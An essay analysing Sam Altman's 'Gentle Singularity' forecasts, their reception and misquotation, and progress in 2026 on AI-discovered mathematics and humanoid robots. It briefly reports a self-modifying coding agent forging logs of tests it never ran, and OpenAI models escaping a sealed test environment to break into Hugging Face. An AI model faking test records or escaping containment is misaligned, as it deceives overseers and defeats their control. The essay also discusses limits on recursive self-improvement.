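# Sam Altman's "Gentle Singularity" forecast of robots building robots and data centers building data centers

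## What Altman wrote, and how it was received and misquoted

*The Gentle Singularity* is an essay of nearly 2,000 words that Sam Altman, a co-founder and the chief executive of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, published on his personal blog on June 10, 2025. He forecast that 2026 would likely bring AI systems able to find novel insights, that 2027 might bring robots able to do tasks in the real world, and that robots able to build other robots were not far off. Altman has a commercial interest in these technologies, including robots. Mossalgue reported in the newsletter The Rundown AI that OpenAI "will definitely" build a humanoid robot.

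The post depends on a few terms that Altman did not define. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave "singularity" its usual meaning in AI in 1993. *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) summarizes it as the point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins improving itself, so fast that people can no longer predict or control what follows. The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized the word with a 2005 book. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts that Kurzweil expected AI to reach human level around 2029 and people to merge with computers around 2045. There is no agreed way to measure whether a singularity has begun.

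"Takeoff" is the period in which AI moves from roughly human ability to far beyond it, a level Altman calls superintelligence. Recursive self-improvement would drive this takeoff, with AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does the research better. A fast takeoff would last days or months, and a slow one would last years or decades. Altman borrowed the phrase "event horizon", which in physics is the boundary around a black hole from behind which nothing returns, to suggest that there is no way back.

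### The forecasts and their hedges

Altman opened with an unhedged claim about the present: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He also stated as fact that agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, had arrived in 2025 and could do "real cognitive work".

Altman wrote that 2026 "will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". "Likely" means a chance above one half, so the forecast could turn out to be wrong. He did not define "novel insights", which could mean anything from a famous proof to a small pattern that nobody had noticed.

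Altman changes the verb for 2027, which "may see the arrival of robots" that do tasks in the real world. Because "may" asserts only a possibility, a 2027 without such robots would not contradict the forecast. His description of the robots is also loose, since factory robots have welded cars for decades.

Altman then wrote that robots that can build other robots, and "in some sense" data centers that can build other data centers, "aren't that far off". He gave no year for this physical loop, so no missed deadline can prove the forecast wrong.

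The next passage is the easiest to mistake for a forecast. In a sentence that begins with "if", Altman supposed that people have to make the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way", but that those robots can then run the entire supply chain, from digging minerals to driving trucks and operating factories. They could then build more robots, which could build more chip fabs and data centers, and "the rate of progress will obviously be quite different". Altman claimed that the result would follow from the condition, but gave neither a probability nor a date for the condition being met. The million is part of the supposition, not a production target.

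His statements about later years are worded more confidently but are less specific. He wrote that one person's ability to get much more done in 2030 than in 2020 "will be a striking change", but gave no figure. He also wrote that intelligence and energy "are going to become wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that the cost of intelligence "should eventually converge to near the cost of electricity" as data center production becomes automated. For 2035 he went back to "maybe", with space colonization and high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces as examples.

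Altman therefore hedged most when his forecast moved from work done on computers to work in the physical world, and he largely stopped hedging about the decade that follows. He was more confident of abundant energy and automated data centers than of the robots that would help build them, though both outcomes require a great deal of physical construction.

### What "gentle" claims

Altman called the singularity "gentle" because he expected the change to feel "impressive but manageable" to people living through it. He gave two reasons. The first is that people get used to things quickly, so wonders "become routine, and then table stakes", meaning the minimum that everyone expects. The second is that exponential growth "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". The mathematics is sound. A quantity that doubles every year will add as much in the coming year as it has accumulated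 in its entire past, so growth looks steep ahead and flat behind from every point on the curve.

Altman's argument that the curve of progress looks alike from every point is in tension with the rest of the post. He described two events that would change the growth rate itself: AI that does a decade's worth of research in a year or a month, and the million humanoids. In both cases, he wrote, the rate of progress would be "quite different". If the growth rate jumps, the curve no longer looks alike from every point, and Altman can't draw comfort from its shape. His remaining reason for comfort is his belief that people can adapt "to almost anything".

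Altman also expected losses, including "whole classes of jobs going away", and he described two steps toward a good result. The first was to solve the alignment problem, which means guaranteeing that AI systems act toward what people collectively want over the long term. The next was to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country.

### Earlier versions of the idea

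Altman had already connected robots with falling costs in his 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything." He argued that the price of many kinds of labor would fall toward zero once powerful AI joined the workforce, and that goods would become cheaper as a result. nishio's summary of the essay lists AI doctors, AI teachers and robots that build. Altman also argued in the essay that robots made by other robots would cost less to rent than robots made by people. By 2025 he was using the idea of robots building robots to make a point about the speed of progress rather than prices.

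Altman's forecasts put insights before robots, and he had written about the order of AI's effects before. When OpenAI presented its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, he recalled on his blog that people had once expected AI to affect physical labor first, then cognitive labor, and creative work perhaps never. He wrote that it now looked as if the order would be the opposite, and concluded that predictions about AI are very difficult to make.

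Most of the remaining parts of the forecast came from two posts in early 2025. In "Reflections", in January, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that works at human level in many fields. He added that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. In "Three Observations", in February, he made three claims about the economics of AI. The first was that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources spent on training and running it, so each equal step up requires multiplying the resources. The second was that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months, compared with a doubling every eighteen months under Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for computer chips. The third was that the value of each equal step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially. Altman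 concluded that investors had no reason to stop increasing their spending exponentially. The June post condenses this reasoning into one line about a "flywheel" of infrastructure construction. The February post also included the idea of gradual change that he later called gentle, in the line "The world will not change all at once; it never does."

In September 2025, Altman wrote in "Abundant Intelligence" that his vision was a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. He said this would take years and require innovation at every level, "from chips to power to building to robotics".

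### How readers took it

Kahn (2025) reported in *Past the event horizon?*, an article in Fortune, that the post caused a stir on social media, where some people guessed at an undisclosed breakthrough and others accused Altman of shameless hype. Kahn thought Altman might be right, and pointed to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program from the researcher Jeff Clune and the Tokyo startup Sakana AI. The program reads the logs of its performance on a coding test, proposes and makes one change to its own code, and takes the test again. It archives working versions, including those that score worse than the versions they came from, so that it can return to an abandoned line of development. Over 80 generations, its score on SWE-Bench, a common test of programming, rose from 20% to 50%.

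The experiment fits Altman's description of the present state as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but it is weaker support for his bolder claim that a takeoff has already started. The program improved the code around a language model without changing the model itself, and the gains remained when the researchers switched to a different model. The program also sometimes forged logs of tests it had never run, which gave Kahn a reason to doubt the word "gentle".

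Paul Roetzer, the founder of the Marketing AI Institute, defended Altman against the charge of hype. Drawing on about a decade of following him, Roetzer said in the institute's account, *Sam Altman*, that Altman generally writes about things he has seen or is very confident of. Altman's record is mixed. He wrote in January 2025 that agents might start work that year, and by June he could report real ones. But in July 2022 he also wrote that Helion, a fusion company in which he had invested, was on pace to produce more energy than it consumed in 2024. It did not. One miss is weak evidence, but this one concerned hardware, as the robot forecasts do.

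TechRadar's *Sam Altman thinks superintelligence is within our grasp* objects instead to the essay's air of inevitability. Its writer found "no room for doubt" in the vision and countered it with an Apple paper, "The Illusion of Thinking", which found that the accuracy of the reasoning models of the day fell to zero on puzzles beyond a certain complexity. The complaint about tone is fair for the opening and the passages on the 2030s, but not for the forecasts for 2026 and 2027, where Altman hedged his verbs. The Apple result described models from early 2025, and the AI discoveries of 2026 have made it a poor guide to what later systems can do.

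James Pethokoukis, who writes the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, read the post as an attempt to calm an anxious public. In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* he noted that Dario Amodei, head of the rival company Anthropic, had just warned of 20 percent unemployment, and that only 17 percent of Americans viewed AI positively in a Pew survey. Pethokoukis leaned toward the gentle thesis because important technologies have historically been slow to get from the laboratory to the market. He doubted the short timeline because, apart from investment and the statements of chief executives, he saw no sign of it in economic data, business adoption or financial markets. In Altman's defense, his dated forecasts are about when systems will arrive, which comes before any effect on the economy. Pethokoukis expected a soft landing because change would be slow, whereas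 Altman expected one even though change would be fast.

Pethokoukis also quoted Ethan Mollick, a commentator on AI, who praised Altman and Amodei for "very bold, very testable predictions". This is generous to Altman, because of his forecasts about insights and robots, only the one for 2026 has both a date and a verb that commits him.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote the most thorough criticism, *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He thanked Altman for publishing his thoughts but objected that the post reassures readers about a future whose default outcome is bad. He argued that people cannot adapt to something that kills them, or compete with something sufficiently more capable than they are. He considered past adjustments to new machinery no guide, because those machines were tools, whereas superintelligence would do both the old jobs and the new ones. Altman's assurance that people in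 the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes seemed to him a very low bar, since the same was true in 1000 BCE. He also objected that Altman's plan amounted to "solve alignment", with no explanation of how. He saw a contradiction in the plan as well, because if AI systems act on what humanity collectively wants, it is unclear how much freedom individual users can have.

Altman did put alignment first, and he wrote only that the best path "might be" the plan he described. Mowshowitz himself defended Altman on another point. When the columnist Matt Yglesias asked which new policies Altman had in mind for a much richer world, Mowshowitz replied that the world is not yet rich enough to adopt them, and that anyone who names painful trade-offs before they become unavoidable invites attack without gaining anything. The central objection still stands, because even if every forecast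 in the post is correct, the post gives no argument that the result will be safe. By December 2026, Altman himself was calling for limits on automated AI research.

Others mocked the title. Daniel Faggella, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that the singularity "sure af won't be gentle", but acknowledged that Altman's incentives made it hard for him to say so. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post suggested that life does not feel strange yet because AI has no body, and that the strangeness will begin when someone calls a plumber and five drones arrive with a plumbing snake.

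### Misquotations

Retellings of the post have tended to remove hedges and add numbers.

| What Altman wrote | The retelling | The change |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 "may see the arrival of robots" that do real-world tasks | Marketing AI Institute: by 2027 robots "will be handling real-world tasks" | A possibility became a prediction |
| One person will get "much more done in 2030" than in 2020 | Marketing AI Institute: productivity in 2030 "could be 10X" that of 2020 | The post has no such figure |
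| Scientists report being "two or three times more productive" | Faster, Please!: gains of 200–300 percent | Two or three times as much is a gain of 100 to 200 percent |
| Robots that build robots "aren't that far off" | Faster, Please!: robots join their own supply chains in the "late 2020s" | The post has no date |
| "We are past the event horizon" | Photo caption above Kahn's column: the horizon "at which AI begins to improve itself" | The definition is the caption writer's |

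The sentence about electricity is also easy to misread, because a cost "near the cost of electricity" can be mistaken for a cost near zero. Electricity has a price, so a system that uses a great deal of it will be expensive to run even if robots build the data center cheaply. Altman put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, about what an oven uses in a little over a second. The electricity for a single question therefore costs almost nothing, but an agent that works for days can use enough for the difference to matter. Altman encouraged the near-zero reading himself when he closed with "intelligence too cheap to meter", which echoes a promise that Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, made about electricity in 1954.

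### Past it, in it, or on the eve of it

Altman has since changed his description of the present twice. On the Relentless podcast of July 25, 2026, he said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation, reached the internet and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the incident did not amount to a singularity. The models were pursuing a task people had set, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

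Riemer and Peter, of the University of Sydney, rejected the July remark. They argued that today's models cannot make themselves smarter because the internal values that determine a model's behavior stay fixed once training ends. The model that broke into Hugging Face, for example, learned nothing from doing so. A better model requires a new training run, which people start. They also denied that AI can "surpass" human intelligence at all, because human and machine intelligence cannot be measured on a single scale. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do.

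Riemer and Peter are correct about fixed values, but the point matters less than they suggest, because recursive self-improvement does not require a model to rewrite itself while it runs. A model can instead do the research that produces its successor, and the question is then how much of that work still needs people. The ladder argument has a similar gap, because an AI that was better than people only at AI research could start the acceleration that Vinge described. Riemer and Peter's argument is stronger on the break-in itself, which they call a failure of OpenAI's security governance. Altman's supporters could not use the break-in as evidence of either feature in Vinge's definition.

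On the a16z podcast released on December 6, 2026, Altman placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity", according to Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. This is compatible with his earlier claim that humanity was past the event horizon, because a traveler who falls into a black hole crosses the event horizon before reaching the singularity. It does not fit his July remark, which placed humanity already in the singularity. Altman also told the podcast's hosts that he could not make a confident prediction about 2029.

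## The 2026 prediction: AI systems that find novel insights

Altman forecast that 2026 would "likely" bring systems able to find novel insights, but he gave no test for what would count. A reasonable test is that a result must be correct, absent from the existing literature, and produced by the system rather than by the person prompting it.

An embarrassment at OpenAI in October 2025 showed why claims of new results need to be checked against the literature. Kevin Weil, then a vice president at the company, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogs them, called the claim a dramatic misrepresentation. "Open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found papers where other people had already solved the problems. Weil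 deleted the post. The solutions were correct, and finding them in the literature was useful.

Under a very loose reading of "novel insights", the forecast would have been true before Altman published it. By late May 2025, Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues had tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 mathematical problems. It slightly improved the best known solution on 23 of them, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Gómez-Serrano thought an expert who put in the time might have obtained any one of these results. The forecast is therefore informative only if "novel insights" refers to results that experts had tried and failed to get.

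The first widely known result of that kind from a language model came in May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a model had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes that announcement as the start of an extraordinary six months.

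### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids such as air and water. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute included the question among its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a blowup can happen.

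For a fluid of constant density, the equations can be arranged to give the outside force f:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure and ν its viscosity, or internal friction. Arranged this way, the formula gives the force needed to produce any chosen motion, so an infinite force would trivially produce a blowup. The hard part is keeping the force smooth while the terms on the right grow without limit, which requires them to cancel almost perfectly. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti, shrinking as it speeds up so that its total energy stays finite.

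OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how people and agents divided the work. Staff started on September 1, after hearing a rumor that two Millennium problems had been solved. They gave groups of agents different versions of every open Millennium problem, asking some groups to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to prove that they can blow up. They also set easier problems, one of which nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours by finding a blowup without outside force in the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Staff then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution, and used the company's coding tool Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first launch.

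Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians intended. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars.

It is harder to determine how much of the insight came from the agents. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the strategy came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. They stacked infinitely many well-behaved flows until the combination blew up. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the sum of the forces was not smooth, and they had not found a way around this.

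There was also a dispute about priority. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used AI models, including OpenAI's, to prove a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method. Bubeck denied that their work had influenced the proof, though Scientific American reported that the method for the full problem was similar. OpenAI wrote that its staff and agents had not seen the pair's work, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

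The dispute matters a great deal for who gets credit, but less for Altman's forecast. Buckmaster and Alpöge did not have a proof for the full Navier–Stokes problem, so the agents could not have copied the last step from them. The Euler result without an outside force is a clearer example, because Bubeck said the agents reached it by entirely different means.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann posed a hypothesis about the zeta function, whose zeros determine how far the count of prime numbers differs from its expected value. It states that every zero outside one well-understood set has a real part of exactly 1/2, which would keep that difference as small as possible.

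In the summer of 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude, the company's model, to make a serious attempt at proving the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that it improved a longstanding lower bound on the share of zeros that obey the hypothesis. The successful attempt was a collaboration between Claude and Alpöge, who had prepared for the problem since his student days. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives a timeline that begins on October 6 with a related argument by OpenAI's model, which helped to start the work, and ends on November 16.

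The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov invented for a simpler setting, where the counterpart of the hypothesis had already been proved. To show that a curve has few points of a certain kind, Stepanov built a function that vanishes many times at each of them. Such a function can vanish only a limited number of times in total, so the more often it vanishes at each point, the fewer points there can be. But vanishing many times at a point is a condition on derivatives, and Alpöge compared carrying this idea over to the integers with trying to differentiate whole numbers.

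Alpöge chose two ideas to combine and found the right setting for them. This led him and Claude to theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, each of which could imitate one extra round of vanishing. Claude then suggested how many to chain together, about √X for a sum over the primes up to X, a number that grows without limit. Alpöge expected that line alone to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He is an expert and steered the work, but he could not have supplied all of it himself. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and that he has little mastery of one of the theories the proof relies on.

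He released the proof on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper, because the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Volunteers confirmed that the code compiles, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves the hypothesis exactly as stated in Mathlib, the community's shared library of formal mathematics. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof, including two that come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false one. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran a separate check at the University of Waterloo and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

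### The Fourier transform

Alpöge's guidance makes it debatable who had the ideas. That is less debatable for OpenAI's mass release of October 6, because most of its results came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report that Torres (2026) summarizes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Quanta counted 377 results and Williams 706, probably because one result can include several papers. Some results had no Lean proof, and Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of these "could have issues".

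One of the results concerned the Fourier transform, which converts a list of n samples, such as a recorded sound, into the strengths of the frequencies it contains. The standard method since 1965, the fast Fourier transform, takes a number of steps proportional to n log n. OpenAI's model found an algorithm that takes slightly fewer.

On November 24 OpenAI went further and settled the minimum number of steps, which is about n√(log n), up to very small extra factors. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains that the result applies to linear circuits, which start from the samples and at each step form a weighted sum of two numbers they already have. The result establishes both that a circuit of that size exists and that no substantially smaller one can. It has a Lean proof, which one outsider has rebuilt and rechecked.

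For a million samples, log n is about 20 in base 2 and its square root is about 4.5, which suggests a saving of more than three quarters. There is no saving in practice so far, because these formulas leave out constant factors. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, called the October algorithm faster only in a "VERY theoretical sense". Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes the same point in *What AI math is like* (2026) about most of the year's AI-discovered algorithms, whose constants are so large that they are slower than the old methods at any practical size. The algorithms are still novel, even though the large constants limit their usefulness.

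The same November release included a proof by OpenAI's model that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the number of operations grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) recalled colleagues who had been extremely confident that the exponent was 2. He had expected that proving any value above 2 would be nearly as hard as resolving P versus NP, the most famous open problem in his field.

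Altman's 2026 forecast came true, and AI achieved much more than he or other forecasters had predicted. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave a 10% chance that AI would solve another Millennium problem after Navier–Stokes by the end of the year. A week before the Riemann proof, forecasters on Metaculus still predicted that proof for 2035.

### Insight and understanding

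In a March interview that Williams quotes, Terence Tao of UCLA said mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. On that view, the answer matters mainly as a sign of new understanding, which an AI might not provide even if it found the answer.

Computers certified the Riemann proof before anyone understood it as a whole. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers is 265 pages long and still depends on thirteen unproved hypotheses. Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

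This lack of understanding matters to Altman's forecast only if "insight" means a grasp of why something is true, rather than just a new and correct result. Even then, it does not refute the forecast. An expert could recognize and admire the idea of the chain of √X theta lifts, even inside a proof that nobody can yet read. Mathematicians have also fully unpacked an AI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, whose implications one of them called "staggering" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The lack of understanding is a stronger objection to the larger promise of Altman's post, that faster science will improve people's lives, because a result that nobody understands is harder to build on.

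### Where an experiment is the test

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check an answer in hours. Medicine has no such check, so a new drug must be tested in patients over weeks or months. Insilico Medicine used generative AI to create rentosertib, a drug for a progressive lung disease. In a trial of 71 patients, which Xu and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, those on the highest daily dose gained an average of 98 milliliters of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. The groups were small, with fewer than 20 patients in each. In September 2026 the company gave the drug to the first patient in a larger trial, which Sanders reports will enroll 320 people over 52 weeks.

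Rentosertib is an example of AI contributing to a laboratory discovery, but it is weak evidence for a forecast about 2026 because the discovery is several years old. Researchers have since been testing whether the drug works, and a faster AI model would not shorten a 52-week trial.

Altman acknowledged the difficulty on the a16z podcast in December 2026. He said that current models are "obviously capable of net new discovery", and that the next generation would invent previously impossible things if it had a lot of computing power and "a data loop of some sort" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*). Lean can provide that loop in mathematics, but in biology it has to come from experiments. Altman expected large advances in biology and medicine next, but admitted experts disagree widely about how much AI can speed them up when experiments are slow and data is scarce.

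### AI that speeds up AI research

Research on AI lies between mathematics and medicine. Its experiments run on computers and many produce a score, but they take time and compute. Altman used the phrase "larval version of recursive self-improvement" to describe people using AI tools in this research, not a system that updates its own code without help.

That use has grown quickly at OpenAI. A company chart that Willison (2026) reproduced shows the median researcher spending almost nothing on AI coding agents in February, about $150 a day in June and about $600 a day by late August. Spending rose steeply from late July, and Willison guessed that this was when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

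Spending shows how heavily researchers use AI, not how much faster AI improves as a result. It can also rise simply because a newer model costs more to run.

How much AI can speed up AI research depends on whether the skill behind the year's proofs carries over to that work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of AI safety, argued after the Riemann proof that the same methods should make AI very good at anything "you can definitely test", including making better AI. Williams considers it possible that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. But AI research may not require such broad ability. Williams thinks proving the Riemann hypothesis resembles the mathematical optimization that makes models more capable, so the proof could foreshadow faster progress, though he says nobody knows for sure.

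By December 2026 Altman wanted common limits on "how fast and how far" full recursive self-improvement may go. He said on the podcast that his confidence that it would go well for people was "not super-high". He argued that people need to understand AI systems well enough to predict what they will do, since "things that we can't understand may also be harder for us to control". A week earlier he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had proposed a limit on how much smarter than people AI may become. Altman described himself as a natural accelerationist who had reached this conclusion with regret. He did not think the limit had to be permanent, because he expected people to get smarter too.

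Altman's call for limits changes what "gentle" means in his forecast. In his 2025 post, he relied on people's ability to adapt as progress accelerated. He asked the world to solve the safety problems, but he did not ask anyone to slow down. Eighteen months later, he accepted that self-improving AI could outrun people's ability to understand and control it, and he made a good outcome depend on rival companies agreeing to hold back.

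## The 2027 prediction: robots that do tasks in the real world

Altman's sentence about 2027 was already true in June 2025 if any robot counts. Welding arms worked in car factories, wheeled robots carried shelves around warehouses, and driverless taxis took paying passengers through several American cities. Each does one kind of job in surroundings that engineers have mapped or arranged for it. The forecast was new only if Altman meant general-purpose robots, which can move from one job to another without a new program for each.

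Even then, the prediction could mean three things. It could mean that one robot does varied tasks at a workplace people have prepared for it. It could mean that the robot does them in a home nobody has prepared, with unfamiliar furniture, lighting and dishes. Or it could mean that robots are so common that people pass them on the street. Altman had described this third possibility shortly before he wrote the post. Hola magazine quoted him as saying that the world hadn't "really had the humanoid robots moment yet", and that it would feel "very sci-fi" when seven robots walk past you on the street.

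### Factory work

The best recent evidence for the workplace reading comes from two Mercedes-Benz plants. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction in words into robot movements, on November 10, 2026. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes tests of the model on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from the American company Apptronik, picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. Another AI model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time.

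That number is hard to interpret. Google did not disclose how long the task took, how many trials there were or how fast the line ran, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report. If the 96% refers to single parts and the errors are independent, a container that needs ten parts would be completely right only about two times in three (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). Someone would then have to check every container, which is part of the labor the robot is supposed to save. The trial shows that a general model can do a real sorting job on a working line, but not that the robot is faster or cheaper than a person. Google and its partners still call it a proof of concept.

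The short preparation time may matter more than the success rate. Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said that a few weeks of extra training had improved the model markedly, and that its performance dropped little when it moved to the real line, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). A few weeks is short for setting up a new kind of automation, though long for teaching a person to sort brackets. Mercedes was already testing an earlier version of the Apollo humanoid at its Berlin factory in March 2025, three months before Altman's post, to carry components and help workers on the line, according to Autocar's *Mercedes-Benz begins using AI robotics to make its cars* (2025).

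A commercial deployment at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, has a longer record. The robot maker Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoids had run there for more than 1,250 hours over eleven months and loaded more than 90,000 parts, or about one every 50 seconds. The humanoids placed sheet-metal parts on a fixture, where ordinary industrial robots welded them. Figure listed zero human interventions per shift as a target, not a measured result.

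Neither plant gave one robot a range of paid jobs. The evidence for variety comes from the laboratory, where Google tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on more than 200 tasks, from closing a toolbox to serving pastries with tongs. Since the same model also did the Mercedes work, it is fair to say that the workplace reading of the prediction has been met before 2027, at least for robots that people train for each site and watch closely. The case would be stronger if a customer were paying for one robot to do different jobs, such as sorting brackets in the morning and packing boxes in the afternoon.

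### Remote operation and robots at home

A video of a robot folding laundry may show a person's skill rather than the robot's. In remote operation, or teleoperation, someone out of view wears a headset showing the robot's camera feed, and the robot copies their hand movements. Robot makers use this to complete tasks their software can't do yet and to record examples for training it.

The home robot NEO, from the company 1X, depends heavily on human operators. When 1X opened orders in October 2025, at $20,000 each, it told buyers that they could schedule a remote employee to take over chores the robot had not learned. Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried NEO before the launch, and a person controlled it for every chore she saw. It took more than a minute to fetch a drink from a refrigerator and about five minutes to put three items into a dishwasher. Because a person was controlling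 NEO, those times reflect its hands and motors rather than its ability to decide what to do.

Remote operation also makes honest demonstrations hard to judge. A robot that moves by itself may be repeating a task that operators have shown it hundreds of times on the same table, so a buyer can't infer much about how it would perform in another kitchen. A company can also count a run as autonomous even if someone stepped in once to free a stuck hand. If the prediction is read as being about robots in homes, a useful demonstration needs to take place in a house that is new to the robot, with a published count of every human intervention.

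Testing in simulation rules out a hidden human operator and makes it easy to put the robot in new rooms. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave general-purpose AI models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten household and light industrial tasks, a model got five practice runs and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested in ten new scenes, each with a different room, layout and lighting. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, fully succeeding in 61 of its 100 scored runs, compared with 43 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

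Results varied widely by task. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brought. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But in 90 attempts, the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

The test shows that a language model can learn to use an unfamiliar body from five attempts and its own notes, which is close to what "general-purpose" ought to mean. It's weaker evidence about what robots can or can't do in real homes. A simulated dish can't break, and its weight and friction only approximate the real thing. Robot companies also mostly use models trained for movement, so the laundry result doesn't mean that no robot can load a washing machine. In Anthropic's own experiments, language models mostly failed when they had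 to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that already handled movement.

Real robots with specialized models do better at chores, though not well enough to be left unsupervised in a house. 智东西 reports that in Google's November tests, the success rate was 75% for taking down a hanging mug and setting it on a table, 62% for hanging up a cardigan and 40% for folding trousers. The previous model's success rate was 0% for both the cardigan and the trousers.

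### The dispute over touch

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum, thinks more data of the present kind won't fix this. In a September 2025 essay, "Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity", he argued against companies that hope to teach robots manual skills by showing them videos of people. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors of one sensitive type alone, and video records none of their signals. Brooks described an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to light a match, although her eyes and muscles worked as before. He also pointed out that AI learned to recognize speech and images from data that engineers had already spent decades learning to capture and prepare, and that touch has no such tradition.

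Within months, the roboticist Benjie Holson, who had shared the doubt, offered a partial answer to it. He had designed household challenges for humanoids, including some that he thought would require a sense of force. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he recounts visiting the startup Physical Intelligence, whose robots put a key into a lock and spread peanut butter using cameras alone. He said he had "wildly underestimated" what vision and simple grippers could do. A camera can apparently detect a good deal of contact indirectly, for instance when a key stops moving or bread bends under a knife.

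This refutes only part of Brooks's argument. The key and peanut butter tasks disprove the stronger claim that a robot needs touch sensors for such jobs. But Physical Intelligence's robots learned from people who operated them remotely, hundreds of times for a single task, so the training data contained the robot's own movements and their results. A video of a person buttering toast contains neither. The work of collecting hundreds of demonstrations remains, and it matters most in homes, where the list of jobs is long.

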